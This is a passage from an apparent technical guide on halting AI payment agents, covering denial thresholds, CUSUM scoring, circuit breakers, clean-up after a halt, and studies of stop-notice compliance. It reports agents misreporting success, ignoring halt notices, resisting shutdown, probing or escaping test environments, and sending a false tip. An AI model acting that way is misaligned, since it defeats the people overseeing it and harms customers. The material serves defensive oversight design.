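         attempt to raise its own limit = 20
each minute:       score = max(0, score - 1)
after each event:  score = score + weight
                   if score >= 20: halt
```

With these illustrative weights, one attempt by the agent to raise its own limit triggers a halt, as do four quick attempts to pay unknown accounts. The score falls by one point a minute, so older events count for less. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights, and a halt based on a score of 20 is harder to justify to an auditor than one based on three refusals in a row.

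The rules can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds and the check refuses every third action. The streak of denials never exceeds one and the failure share settles at about a third, so neither rule halts the agent. The running total reaches its limit of 20 after ten minutes, and the weighted score, at two points a denial, reaches its limit after six and a half. A firm can run several rules side by side and halt the agent when any one of them fires.

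### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker, which programmers place between a program and a system it calls, is usually based on a rolling window. Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation for a Java library, describes the breaker's three normal states. The states' names come from electrical circuits, where a closed switch lets current flow.

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker records whether each succeeded.
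- **Open:** the breaker rejects every call for a set time.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few calls through as a test and rejects the rest until those have finished.

By default, the breaker opens when at least 50% of the last 100 calls have failed, and it needs 100 recorded calls before it calculates a rate. Suppose the payment agent from the earlier example, which sends two payments a second, has been working normally when the payment system crashes. The breaker opens after 50 failures, or 25 seconds. If the breaker had no calls on record when the crash happened, it would take 50 seconds to open.

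The breaker then rejects calls for 60 seconds, after which the next call moves it to half-open. In this state it allows ten test calls. If five or more fail, it opens again; otherwise it closes and normal work resumes. Automatic recovery makes sense when the payment system was at fault. It makes much less sense when the agent was at fault, because the test calls are real payments and the firm would be testing a suspect agent with customers' money.

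Resilience4j also has a "forced open" state, which rejects every call until somebody resets the breaker or changes its state. This is closer to a kill switch for an agent, provided all of the agent's actions pass through the breaker. However, the breaker records no measurements of the calls it rejects in this state, so the firm needs another log to find out what the agent tried to do while blocked.

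The library lets a firm choose which errors count as failures, and this choice can distort a trigger based on denials. By default, the breaker counts every exception (the signal software raises when something goes wrong) as a failure. If the firm lists only network errors as failures, the breaker counts all other exceptions as successes unless the firm configures it to ignore them. Denials raised as exceptions would then lower the measured failure rate, making an agent that kept hitting its limits look healthier.

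Other libraries use different defaults. SmallRye's *Circuit Breaker* uses a window of 20 calls and counts each automatic retry as a separate call. With three retries per payment, five stuck payments would fill the window. Helidon's *CircuitBreaker (faulttolerance) Configuration*, for version 3, sets a failure threshold of 60% and a wait of only five seconds before trying calls again. These general-purpose settings are too lenient for a payment agent. Under Resilience4j's defaults, an agent that fails on four payments in every ten could run indefinitely.

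### Denial limits in Claude Code

Claude Code is one of the few products with a published limit on denials. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user to approve actions again. Users can't change either limit. Within a session, the total resets only when it reaches 20. Some technical failures don't count, such as when a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request.

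The pause works only if somebody is there to answer. When a program runs Claude Code without a user, and the firm has not set up another way to approve actions, the software refuses the blocked action but Claude keeps working even after reaching the limit. An unattended agent processing payments overnight would therefore need a separate halt, because it could try again after three refusals.

Approval may be a weak safeguard even when a user is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. Users may also look more closely at a prompt that follows three blocks. But approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on, so one careless click can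 end the pause.

For more serious behaviour, Anthropic uses a threshold of one. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank could apply the same rule to an agent that tries to change its own permissions or delete its log. A payment agent has no legitimate reason to do either, so there is no benefit in waiting for a second attempt.

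### When every action is permitted and wrong

Some harmful actions produce no errors or denials. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. This took a single submission and moved no money, and a trigger that counts failures or repeated actions would not have fired.

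In a bank, the equivalent might be a payment to the wrong company on the approved list, for an amount under the limit. The instruction would pass the permission check and the payment system would report success, so even a hundred such payments would not set off a trigger that counts errors or denials. A cap on money moved would limit the damage, but the agent could keep paying the wrong companies until it reached the cap.

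A trigger can miss failures if it relies on the agent to report them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. One agent reported that it had finished converting a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A trigger relying on that report would have recorded the task as a success.

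Firms have to find these errors by comparing what the agent did with records it doesn't control. Software can match each payment against the purchase order and the delivery note, and a trigger can count the mismatches. Where no such record exists, staff can check a random sample. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and staff always recognise a wrong one, checking 30 actions a day gives about a 45% chance of finding at least one. Checking 100 raises it to about 87%. Staff would still find the error only after the money had gone, so sampling can only prevent later bad payments.

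## How to choose a threshold

A low threshold stops a faulty agent sooner, which limits the damage it can do, but also interrupts healthy agents more often. Two figures describe this trade-off. The average number of calls (actions the agent attempts) between false halts shows how often the trigger stops an agent that is working properly. The average delay to detection is the average number of calls a faulty agent makes before the trigger stops it. The statistician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of this trade-off in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He fixed the shortest acceptable interval between false alarms, then looked for the rule with the shortest delay in the worst case.

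### Three denials in a row

Suppose a payment agent makes 600 calls an hour, day and night. The permission check refuses 1% of its calls when the agent is healthy and 10% when it is faulty. The 1% rate is close to one seen in practice. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send risky actions to a second AI agent for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer refused 7 of 720 actions in a snapshot of internal use.

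The bank halts the payment agent after three denials in a row. If every call has the same chance *p* of a denial, whatever happened before, the average wait is:

```
calls until three denials in a row = (1 - p³) / (p³ × (1 - p))
```

The formula extends the run by one denial at a time. A healthy agent gets its first denial after 100 calls on average. For two in a row, the next call must also be denied, which happens one time in a hundred, so the average is (100 + 1) / 0.01 = 10,100 calls. Three in a row takes (10,100 + 1) / 0.01 = 1,010,100 calls, or 70 days. For the faulty agent, the averages for one, two and three in a row are 10, 110 and 1,110 calls, so the trigger takes nearly two hours on average to stop it.

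If each agent is falsely halted once every seventy days, a bank running 500 such agents would see about seven false halts a day across 7.2 million calls.

To compare thresholds, suppose every call the agent makes while faulty loses €150 on average.

| Denials in a row | False halts per agent per year | Delay to detection | Loss per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 520 | 110 calls (11 minutes) | €16,500 |
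| 3 | 5.2 | 1,110 calls (1 hour 51 minutes) | €166,500 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 11,110 calls (18.5 hours) | €1,666,500 |

If a false halt costs €500 in staff time and late payments, and each agent develops one such fault a year, the yearly cost per agent is about €277,000 with two denials, €169,000 with three and €1.67 million with four. Three is the cheapest of these thresholds but still expensive, and no threshold falls between them. Each extra denial makes false halts about 100 times rarer and detection ten times slower.

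Under the three-denial rule, about one fault in twenty would also run far longer than the average, for more than 3,300 calls, and cost roughly €500,000.

### When denials come in clusters

The formula treats each call as independent of the last, which is rarely true of denials. If a supplier is missing from the approved list, the agent may retry the payment or try to pay the same supplier's next invoice, and the check will deny either payment.

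Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but half of all denials are immediately followed by another. The average cluster then contains two denials, so a new cluster starts about every 200 calls. A quarter of the clusters reach a third denial (a half times a half). The healthy agent then has a false halt about every 800 calls, or every 80 minutes, and the bank with 500 agents has about 9,000 false halts a day instead of seven.

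The bank could not have foreseen this from its average denial rate. A firm that sets a threshold from averages alone can be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, so it also needs to measure how often one denial follows another. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2022) gives methods for calculating the wait for a run of a given length, whether events are independent or each depends on the one before.

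The share of sessions that include a denial doesn't show whether denials cluster. Anthropic reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial, but each of those sessions could have contained one denial or twenty.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two fairly small language models as airline and retail service agents, with a verifier that could reject an action up to three times before the software let it through. Of 2,414 sequences of consecutive rejections, over 95% ended after one rejection and 28 reached three. An agent was therefore much more likely to be rejected again after two rejections (at least 23% of cases) than after one (under 5%). In each sequence that reached three, the reason for the rejection was the same every time.

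Sah and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if three rejections in a row had ended the task. Of the 28 tasks affected, only one had gone on to succeed. On this evidence, three rejections in a row are a good sign that an agent is stuck, but a limit set there is a poor way to find agents that break rules one at a time, since almost all the runs were too short to trigger it.

### A score that weighs every call

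The three-denial rule discards most of its evidence. After two denials, one allowed call and two more denials, it counts only the last two denials. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score instead.

The score compares two explanations for each call: the agent is faulty, or it is healthy. A faulty agent is ten times as likely as a healthy one to have a call denied (10% against 1%) and 0.909 times as likely to have one allowed (90% against 99%). Multiplying these ratios over a series of calls gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the series is if the agent is faulty than if it is healthy. The score adds the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves, so a denial adds ln(10) = 2.303 and an allowed call adds ln(0.909) = −0.095.

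```
after each call:
    if denied: score = score + 2.303
    else:      score = max(0, score - 0.095)
    if score >= 13.815: halt
```

The score never falls below zero, because a fault can begin at any moment and months of earlier good behaviour shouldn't offset it. One denial raises the score by about as much as 24 allowed calls lower it. Six denials in a row, seven within 31 calls, or eight within 56 trigger a halt.

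The threshold, 13.815, is the natural logarithm of 1,000,000, and it guarantees that false halts are at least a million calls apart on average. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the proof, which works like a series of fair bets. Before every call, a bettor stakes a new €1 on a fault, and each stake is multiplied by the ratio from then on. While the agent is healthy, the ratio averages exactly 1 per call, since 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so after *n* calls the bets are worth a total of €*n* on average. A halt requires a single bet to have reached €1,000,000, so a false halt takes at least a million calls on average.

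The delay depends on the average change in the score per call once the agent is faulty, which is 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.144. This number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily the two conditions can be told apart. Dividing the threshold by the unrounded divergence gives a delay of 96 calls, or just under ten minutes. This ratio is also close to the shortest delay that any rule with the same guarantee can achieve, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026). About 19 faults in 20 end within 200 calls.

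At €150 a call, the average fault now costs about €14,400 instead of €166,500. The larger figure would exceed DORA's €100,000 loss threshold, one of the criteria for a major incident. Adding at most five false halts a year at €500 each brings the yearly cost per agent to about €17,000, a tenth of the cost under the three-denial rule.

The guarantee is also conservative. With these rates, the true average is nearer 30 million calls between false halts, or about one false halt every four days across the 500 agents. A firm could lower the threshold and still average more than a million calls between false halts. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, which applies CUSUM to deaths after operations, searches numerically for the threshold that gives the hospital the interval it wants between false alarms. A bank can do the same by simulation.

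When an agent fails so completely that the check denies every call, the three-denial rule stops it after 18 seconds, while CUSUM takes 36. But CUSUM detects partial faults earlier, and few firms would give that up to save 18 seconds.

### Clusters and repeated checks

CUSUM needs the calls to be close to independent, though not fully so. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that a bound on false alarms of this kind holds if the chance of an event, given everything that came before, never exceeds the baseline. The clustered example breaks this condition, because the chance of a denial jumps from 1% to 50% straight after another denial. A cluster of six would then trigger a false halt about every 6,400 calls, and clusters close together would add more. This is better than a false halt every 800 calls, but far worse than one every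 million.

The simplest remedy is to count repeated attempts at the same action as one denial and use a separate trigger to catch loops. Alternatively, the firm can measure how often healthy agents get a second denial after a first and give those second denials less weight.

A firm that monitors a rolling average risks a false alarm each time it checks, and an ordinary significance test only accounts for one check. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested monitors that watch for changes in AI systems used to grade other AI systems. When nothing had changed, a rolling test raised a false alarm 75% of the time with one dataset and 67% with another. A sequential test, which is designed for checking after every observation, did so about 3% of the time.

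### Setting the figures in practice

The healthy denial rate should come from shadow running, in which the trigger runs alongside the real agent and records when it would have halted the agent, but cannot halt it. In a day, the example agent makes 14,400 calls and gets about 144 denials, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.84% and 1.16% if denials are independent. If they cluster as described above, the same precision takes three days. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* examines how estimating the baseline from limited data changes the interval between false alarms, and the change can be large. If the true rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the three-denial rule would produce a false halt every 300,000 calls instead of every million.

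Once the firm has the log, it can replay it through several rules and count the false halts directly, including those that come in clusters. As a rough guide, three million calls without a false halt give 95% confidence that false halts are at least a million calls apart on average. One agent needs 208 days to make three million calls. A group of 500 needs ten hours, but the firm should keep logging for at least a month so that the log includes the month-end rush.

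If shadow running shows too many false halts, the permission check may need adjusting before the threshold does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on its coding agent's actions. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. When a slower second stage reviewed those blocks, the figure fell to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real calls. If wrong refusals were independent, this would lengthen the interval between runs of three wrong refusals in a row from about 1,800 calls to 15.7 million. However, in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the share that the check let through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

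#### Different limits for different actions

One threshold for everything an agent does will be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which tests whether coding agents recognise when a task has become impossible, sets the number of failures by the type of fault. It requires three connection errors in a row, because a temporary fault returns the same error twice before clearing. For a read-only file system, one error is enough. A bank could likewise halt a payment agent on its third timeout, but on its first attempt to change its own permissions.

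Splitting the counts leaves fewer calls in each, which slows detection. Medical statisticians avoid this by keeping one score and adjusting the weights. They do so because a death after a routine operation is stronger evidence of a problem than a death after a dangerous one. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* sets out the calculation. In the example, denying an ordinary payment still adds 2.30. For payments to new suppliers, where the check might refuse 20% even when the agent is healthy, a denial adds only 1.30 and an allowed payment subtracts 1.10.

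#### Counting calls instead of minutes

The weighted score in the previous section fell by one point a minute, and *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) found a serious weakness in scores that fade with time. Modgil used the errors from 20 recorded runs of a coding agent and varied only the pause between actions. With no pause, a score with a half-life of 150 seconds rose above its threshold in every run and stayed there. With pauses of a minute or more, it never reached the threshold. In most runs, the change happened at a pause of between 1 and 30 seconds. The example agent acts every six seconds, so a slower model or a new approval step could silently disable its trigger. A CUSUM updated only on each call gave identical results at every speed.

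Published limits on denials also count actions. Claude Code's limit of 20 per session, described earlier, would be a poor fit for an agent that runs for months. At a 0.4% rate of wrong refusals, a healthy agent reaches 20 after about 5,000 checked actions, or little more than eight hours at 600 an hour. Codex counts only recent actions. It interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. At a 10% denial rate, 50 reviews contain only five denials on average, so the fault in the example could continue for some time under that limit too.

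#### A cap on money at risk

A faulty agent that produces no denials never raises the score, so the firm needs a monetary cap that applies whatever the error rate. The cap should be the largest loss the firm will accept from one agent before anybody investigates, say €50,000. The software adds up the agent's payments that nobody has yet matched to an independent record, and stops the agent before the total exceeds the cap.

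The check must run before each payment is sent, because otherwise one large payment could take the total far over the cap. The cap must also leave room for normal work. If an agent working normally usually has €80,000 in unmatched payments, the firm must match them faster or accept a higher cap.

The bank also needs a cap on the combined losses of all 500 agents. If each agent could lose €50,000, the individual caps would allow a total loss of €25 million.

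#### When to revise

A new model, a new tool or a change to the permission rules can suddenly alter the healthy denial rate. After each of these changes, the firm should return to shadow running, keeping the money cap in force and the old trigger running until it has a new baseline. The old trigger may cause some false halts, but removing it would weaken the safeguards on the agent when its behaviour is least familiar.

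### Measurements on real agents

Several recent studies measure stopping rules on language-model agents, but none tested a bank's payment or account agent. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that could fail without warning. The agents whose judgments the team recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet even after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents usually kept searching, and stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions.

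When a tool was failing, software that forced the agent to answer at that point improved results for every model. Putting the same rule in the agent's instructions only partly worked, and some models did not follow it. The threshold, like the rest of the kill switch, therefore belongs in software outside the agent.

The team chose a threshold of five because it worked best on 100 practice questions, where a faulty tool recovered after at most three failures. When recovery took longer, the rule could stop the attempts just before the tool began working again. A bank would face the same problem if it copied a threshold from a system with shorter outages than its own.

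A rule can also limit the chance of wrongly halting a run at any point during a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns an AI model's scores for each step into such a rule. On one set of questions, with the limit on false halts set at 40%, the rule stopped 78% of the runs that would have failed and 31% of those that would have succeeded. Using the raw scores stopped 84% of the failing runs, but also 60% of the successful ones.

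A bank would want a much lower limit than 40%. According to the formula, a firm needs records of at least 299 successful tasks to keep false halts below 1% of successful tasks with 95% confidence. With fewer records, the method never halts anything.

Two studies of wasted computing show the same trade-off with real agents. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped agents when they predicted that they could not finish. With GPT-5.2, this saved 64% of the text processing on failed tasks but wrongly stopped 6.6% of runs. With Claude Opus, it saved 28% and wrongly stopped 2.2%. *AgentStop* (2026) cut wasted energy by over 20% while losing less than 5% of task success, and found that stopping as early as possible could reduce the saving. Both studies assume that a missed failure only wastes computing, so a bank can't use their thresholds for payments.

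Adding up evidence has also helped in tests on language models. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looked for the point where a model's text begins to contain invented facts. At the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM found it 4.5 tokens (short pieces of text) sooner than a threshold applied to each score separately.

### Rare faults, moving baselines and shared causes

The guarantee on false halts depends only on the denial rate of a healthy agent, which the firm can measure. The 10% rate assumed for a faulty agent is a guess, because serious faults are rare and a new agent may never have had one. A wrong guess affects how quickly the trigger responds. If the real fault raises denials to 30%, the same CUSUM detects it in about 22 calls.

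With these weights, the score rises on average only when the denial rate is above about 4%. If denials rise only to 2%, the score falls on average and a halt may take a very long time. The firm could choose weights for a 2% fault instead, but detection would still take about 3,500 calls, or nearly six hours. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also makes the point that smaller changes in financial data take longer to detect. The firm should tune the score to the smallest fault it needs to stop quickly and rely on the money cap for anything smaller.

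Monitoring the whole mix of agents' actions may reveal a slow fault earlier than counting forbidden ones. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), on groups of AI agents in regulated finance, compared the two methods in a simulation. At a similar rate of false alarms, monitoring the mix gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a visible violation, against 12 for counting forbidden actions. The simulation favoured monitoring the mix because harmless actions always shifted before forbidden ones increased, which may not happen in a real fault.

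Healthy rates also move over time, as suppliers change and customers ask for different things. Updating the baseline continuously can hide a fault. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the reference value for a CUSUM kept absorbing readings taken after the change, and the score stalled. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold automatically to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. That helps with harmless drift, but the software may also adjust to a long fault. For a payment agent, a fixed baseline that staff revise on a schedule is safer, because they have to look at why the rate has changed.

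The most expensive weakness is that agents can fail together. If a faulty model update hits all 500 agents at once, the bank loses about €7.2 million (500 times €14,400) even if every trigger works as intended. To limit this loss, the bank should run a second CUSUM on the combined calls of all the agents. Together they make 83 calls a second, so this score needs a higher threshold of ln(1,000,000,000), which puts false halts at least 139 days apart on average if denials are independent. The combined score would still detect a fault in all 500 agents after about 143 calls, or less than two seconds. That limits the loss to about €21,500, plus whatever the agents send before the halt takes effect.

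The combined score can't replace the individual ones, because a single faulty agent raises the overall denial rate only from 1% to 1.018%. The combined score can also trigger false halts when healthy agents are denied for a shared reason. For example, an outdated supplier list would make the check refuse payments from hundreds of them at once. The bank can limit the disruption by having the combined trigger stop only the type of action being denied, such as payments to new suppliers, while the agents carry on with the rest.

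## What happens when the halt fires

When a trigger fires, the agent is usually partway through a task. Blocking its next action is fairly simple, but partly completed actions are harder to deal with because the firm has to find each one and then finish it, reverse it or hand it to staff.

### A payment run cut short

Suppose the payment agent is working through 100 invoices of €2,000 each. For each invoice it makes one call to debit the payer's account in the ledger (the bank's record of balances) and another to put the transfer in a queue. The bank's payment system sends the queued transfers, and the agent marks an invoice as paid once the receiving bank confirms the money has arrived. When the halt fires, the payments are in four different states:

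| State | Payments | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sent, confirmed and marked as paid | 70 | Leave them, and check later whether they were correct |
| Sent but not confirmed | 4 | Find out what happened before resending anything |
| Debited and waiting in the queue | 20 | Cancel the transfer, then reverse the debit |
| Debited but not yet in the queue | 6 | Reverse the debit |

Now suppose an operator simply kills the agent's process and restarts it an hour later. Killing the agent doesn't empty the queue, so the payment system still sends the 20 waiting transfers. Nobody marks those invoices as paid, because that was the agent's job, so the restarted agent finds 30 unpaid invoices and pays them all. Twenty suppliers are paid twice, which makes €40,000 in duplicate payments, or €48,000 if the four unconfirmed transfers also went through. For each of the six half-written payments,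 the payer is debited €2,000 twice but the supplier receives it once, so the ledger contains €12,000 of debits that match no transfer.

A halted trading agent can leave orphaned orders, which stay live on an exchange with no program managing them, unless the firm cancels them. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to do this. The halt may also come after the agent has bought shares but before it has sold the futures contract meant to offset the risk.

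Few agent systems are built to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of continuously running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It lists duplicate side effects after a restart among the typical failures.

### The halt, step by step

The halt should begin by making the payment agent's permission check refuse everything, so that the agent can't start new side effects and the list of unfinished payments stops growing. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same order when a user interrupts an agent. The system first withdraws the old run's authority to affect anything, and only then limits the run's remaining work.

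The refusal has to take effect quickly. If the system checks the agent's status only every five seconds, an agent that sends two payments a second can send ten more after the halt. TechTarget recommends sending the stop command directly to each component instead of waiting for the component to poll for it. It also suggests locking or restricting the agent if it loses contact with the kill switch, since a network fault could otherwise disable the switch.

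The payment queue needs its own block because queued payments no longer depend on the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this with small scripted scenarios in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. An action that was already scheduled still went ahead when they only cancelled the task or only withdrew its authority, but the system that carries out the action rejected it when they also placed a block there.

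Next, the bank revokes the agent's credentials, which closes routes that bypass the permission check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's main authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, so the bank would not have to find each sub-agent. However, Zhu and Wang point out that a system may have stored the old permission, or accepted a job that never checks the credential again. If a system serves more than one client, such as a currency-conversion service that handles jobs for both the payment agent and a trading desk, the bank should block only the payment agent's jobs.

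The clean-up also needs credentials, so a separate recovery program should do it with its own credentials. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, likewise requires separate authorisation for any action that offsets an earlier one.

The recovery program then cancels the 20 queued transfers. It should reverse each debit only after the queue confirms that the transfer will not go out, or the bank may pay the supplier with its own money. An acknowledgement is not enough because, according to Zhu and Wang, the standard protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive just as the transfer leaves.

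Some work has to finish after the halt. The bank can't stop a transfer already on its way to another bank, so the recovery program waits for the outcome up to a deadline and then passes the case to staff. The program should also let a database write finish, because cutting one off can create another half-written record. For the six half-written payments, it could either send the money or reverse the debits. Reversing them is safer, because the money hasn't left and a suspect agent chose the payments.

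*Cordon* (2026), a system for managing agents' actions as transactions, makes a similar distinction. Software can roll back local changes, but effects outside the system have to be delayed, audited or compensated for. Compensation means taking a new action to offset the old one, such as requesting a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long task into small steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes it.

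*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends writing the compensating action into the policy that authorises the original action, so that staff don't have to invent it during an incident. It also notes that some effects, such as a sent email, have no remedy, and that undoing one agent's work is difficult when other agents have acted at the same time.

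Before anyone restarts the agent, the software must save a record of the state of its work at the halt. For each payment, this should include the invoice number, the payment reference, the last confirmed step and the ledger entries. The record also needs to show which trigger fired, when it fired, and what the agent had recently read. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it. If a supplier's account number turns out to be wrong, staff can then find every payment that relied on it.

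People should get an alert as soon as the block is in place, and a fuller report when the clean-up ends. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives one of three results: the old authority can cause no further effects, something is still live, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. A timeout never counts as success. In the example, the report would list 70 payments completed, 20 cancelled, six reversed and four unknown.

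### Transfers with an unknown outcome

The four unconfirmed transfers are the most likely to be duplicated. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle unconfirmed actions, using nine recent models and simulated services for billing, email and other tasks. In runs where the action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of these runs.

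Checking failed when the original request was still on its way. The agents found no sign of the action and sent it again, and then the first request arrived. The same six models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. GPT-6 Astra did best at 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68%. Waiting longer helped only partly. When requests were delayed by between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

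A more reliable remedy is to attach an idempotency key, a unique reference, to each request. The receiving system carries out at most one request per key and ignores any repeats. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again.

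Anyone who resends a payment after a halt needs the original key, so the saved record should include the payment reference. A restarted agent that generates new keys loses the protection against duplicate payments. If the payment system doesn't accept keys, staff should wait for a final status from the payment network before resending. Paying a supplier a day late is usually cheaper than paying twice and asking for the money back.

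Li didn't test halts, but a halt creates the same uncertainty about every request in transit. In 90% of Li's runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Staff should therefore reconcile the books from the ledger, the payment network's records and the invoice list, without relying on the agent's report. The books are reconciled when each paid invoice matches one debit and one transfer, with no debits or transfers left over.

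### Asking the model to stop

A firm can put the kill switch in an instruction to the model, in the software framework that runs the agent, or in a gate outside both. An instruction is the easiest to add, but it works only if the model follows it.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often models comply with two kinds of notice. "Deny" is a request to leave a server before starting work, and "halt" is a request to stop partway through. Neither notice blocks anything, unlike a denial from a permission check.

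In the "deny" test, the agent had working credentials and a harmless task, checking free disk space. The notice appeared when it connected. In the "halt" test, the agent was running a short series of read-only checks on the server, and the notice appeared after its first or second command.

| Model | Left after "deny" | Stopped after "halt" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
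| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

Llama registered the "deny" notice in only three of its 20 attempts, so its result is weak evidence about obedience. Gemini was the least obedient of the other four at the start of a task but the only one that stopped during it, so a firm can't use obedience at one stage to predict obedience at the other.

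The placement of the "halt" notice affected whether the two OpenAI models mentioned it, but not whether they stopped. In the main test, they always acknowledged the notice when it appeared in the conversation and never when it appeared in a command's output. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average in both cases. The task was short, so some agents may have been finishing up rather than ignoring the notice, but a payment agent that did the same could send more money.

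Munirathinam also tested software that ends the agent's run as soon as the halt text appears. It stopped all 120 runs across six models, as expected, since it doesn't let the model continue. Asking the agents to stop worked 28 times in 120 runs of the same simulated task.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and are much older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Li tested. Newer models may obey more often, but a firm would have to measure this again after every model update.

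Stronger wording may not help either. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, told them to allow it. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. A plain-text stop command therefore needs a way to prove who sent it.

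### What agent frameworks leave running

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that calls the model, runs its tools and provides controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. These controls don't rely on the model's obedience, but they may stop less than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks against four promises:

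- **Approval:** while the run waits for a person's decision, no action subject to the control takes effect.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never happens.
- **Resuming:** each action happens at most once.
- **Cancellation and time limits:** once the framework reports that the run has stopped, nothing more happens.

The frameworks' makers don't formally guarantee all of this. Khan inferred the promises from the controls' names, documentation and practical guides. He leaves open whether each gap is a bug or a design choice. The tests used small fixed programs without an AI model, so the results reflect the frameworks alone.

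| Framework | Acts while awaiting approval | Repeats an action after resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

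A "yes" means the fault occurred in at least one setup. In the Python frameworks, for example, cancellation failed when a tool ran on a separate thread, but the simpler setups Khan tested stopped properly.

The approval fault arises when an agent proposes two actions in the same step and only one of them needs approval. Suppose the account agent proposes to close a customer's account, which needs approval, and to pay out the remaining balance, which doesn't. The framework holds the closure but makes the payout, so the customer has already been paid by the time an employee rejects the closure. A faster decision wouldn't help, because the framework makes the payout before it can accept an answer.

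Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check that the fault wasn't limited to a few hand-written examples. All 577 actions scheduled alongside a pause ran during it, while none of the 694 scheduled for after the pause did.

Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks known to trigger the fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The framework let the action through every time a model proposed the two actions together, so the differences came entirely from how often each model did so.

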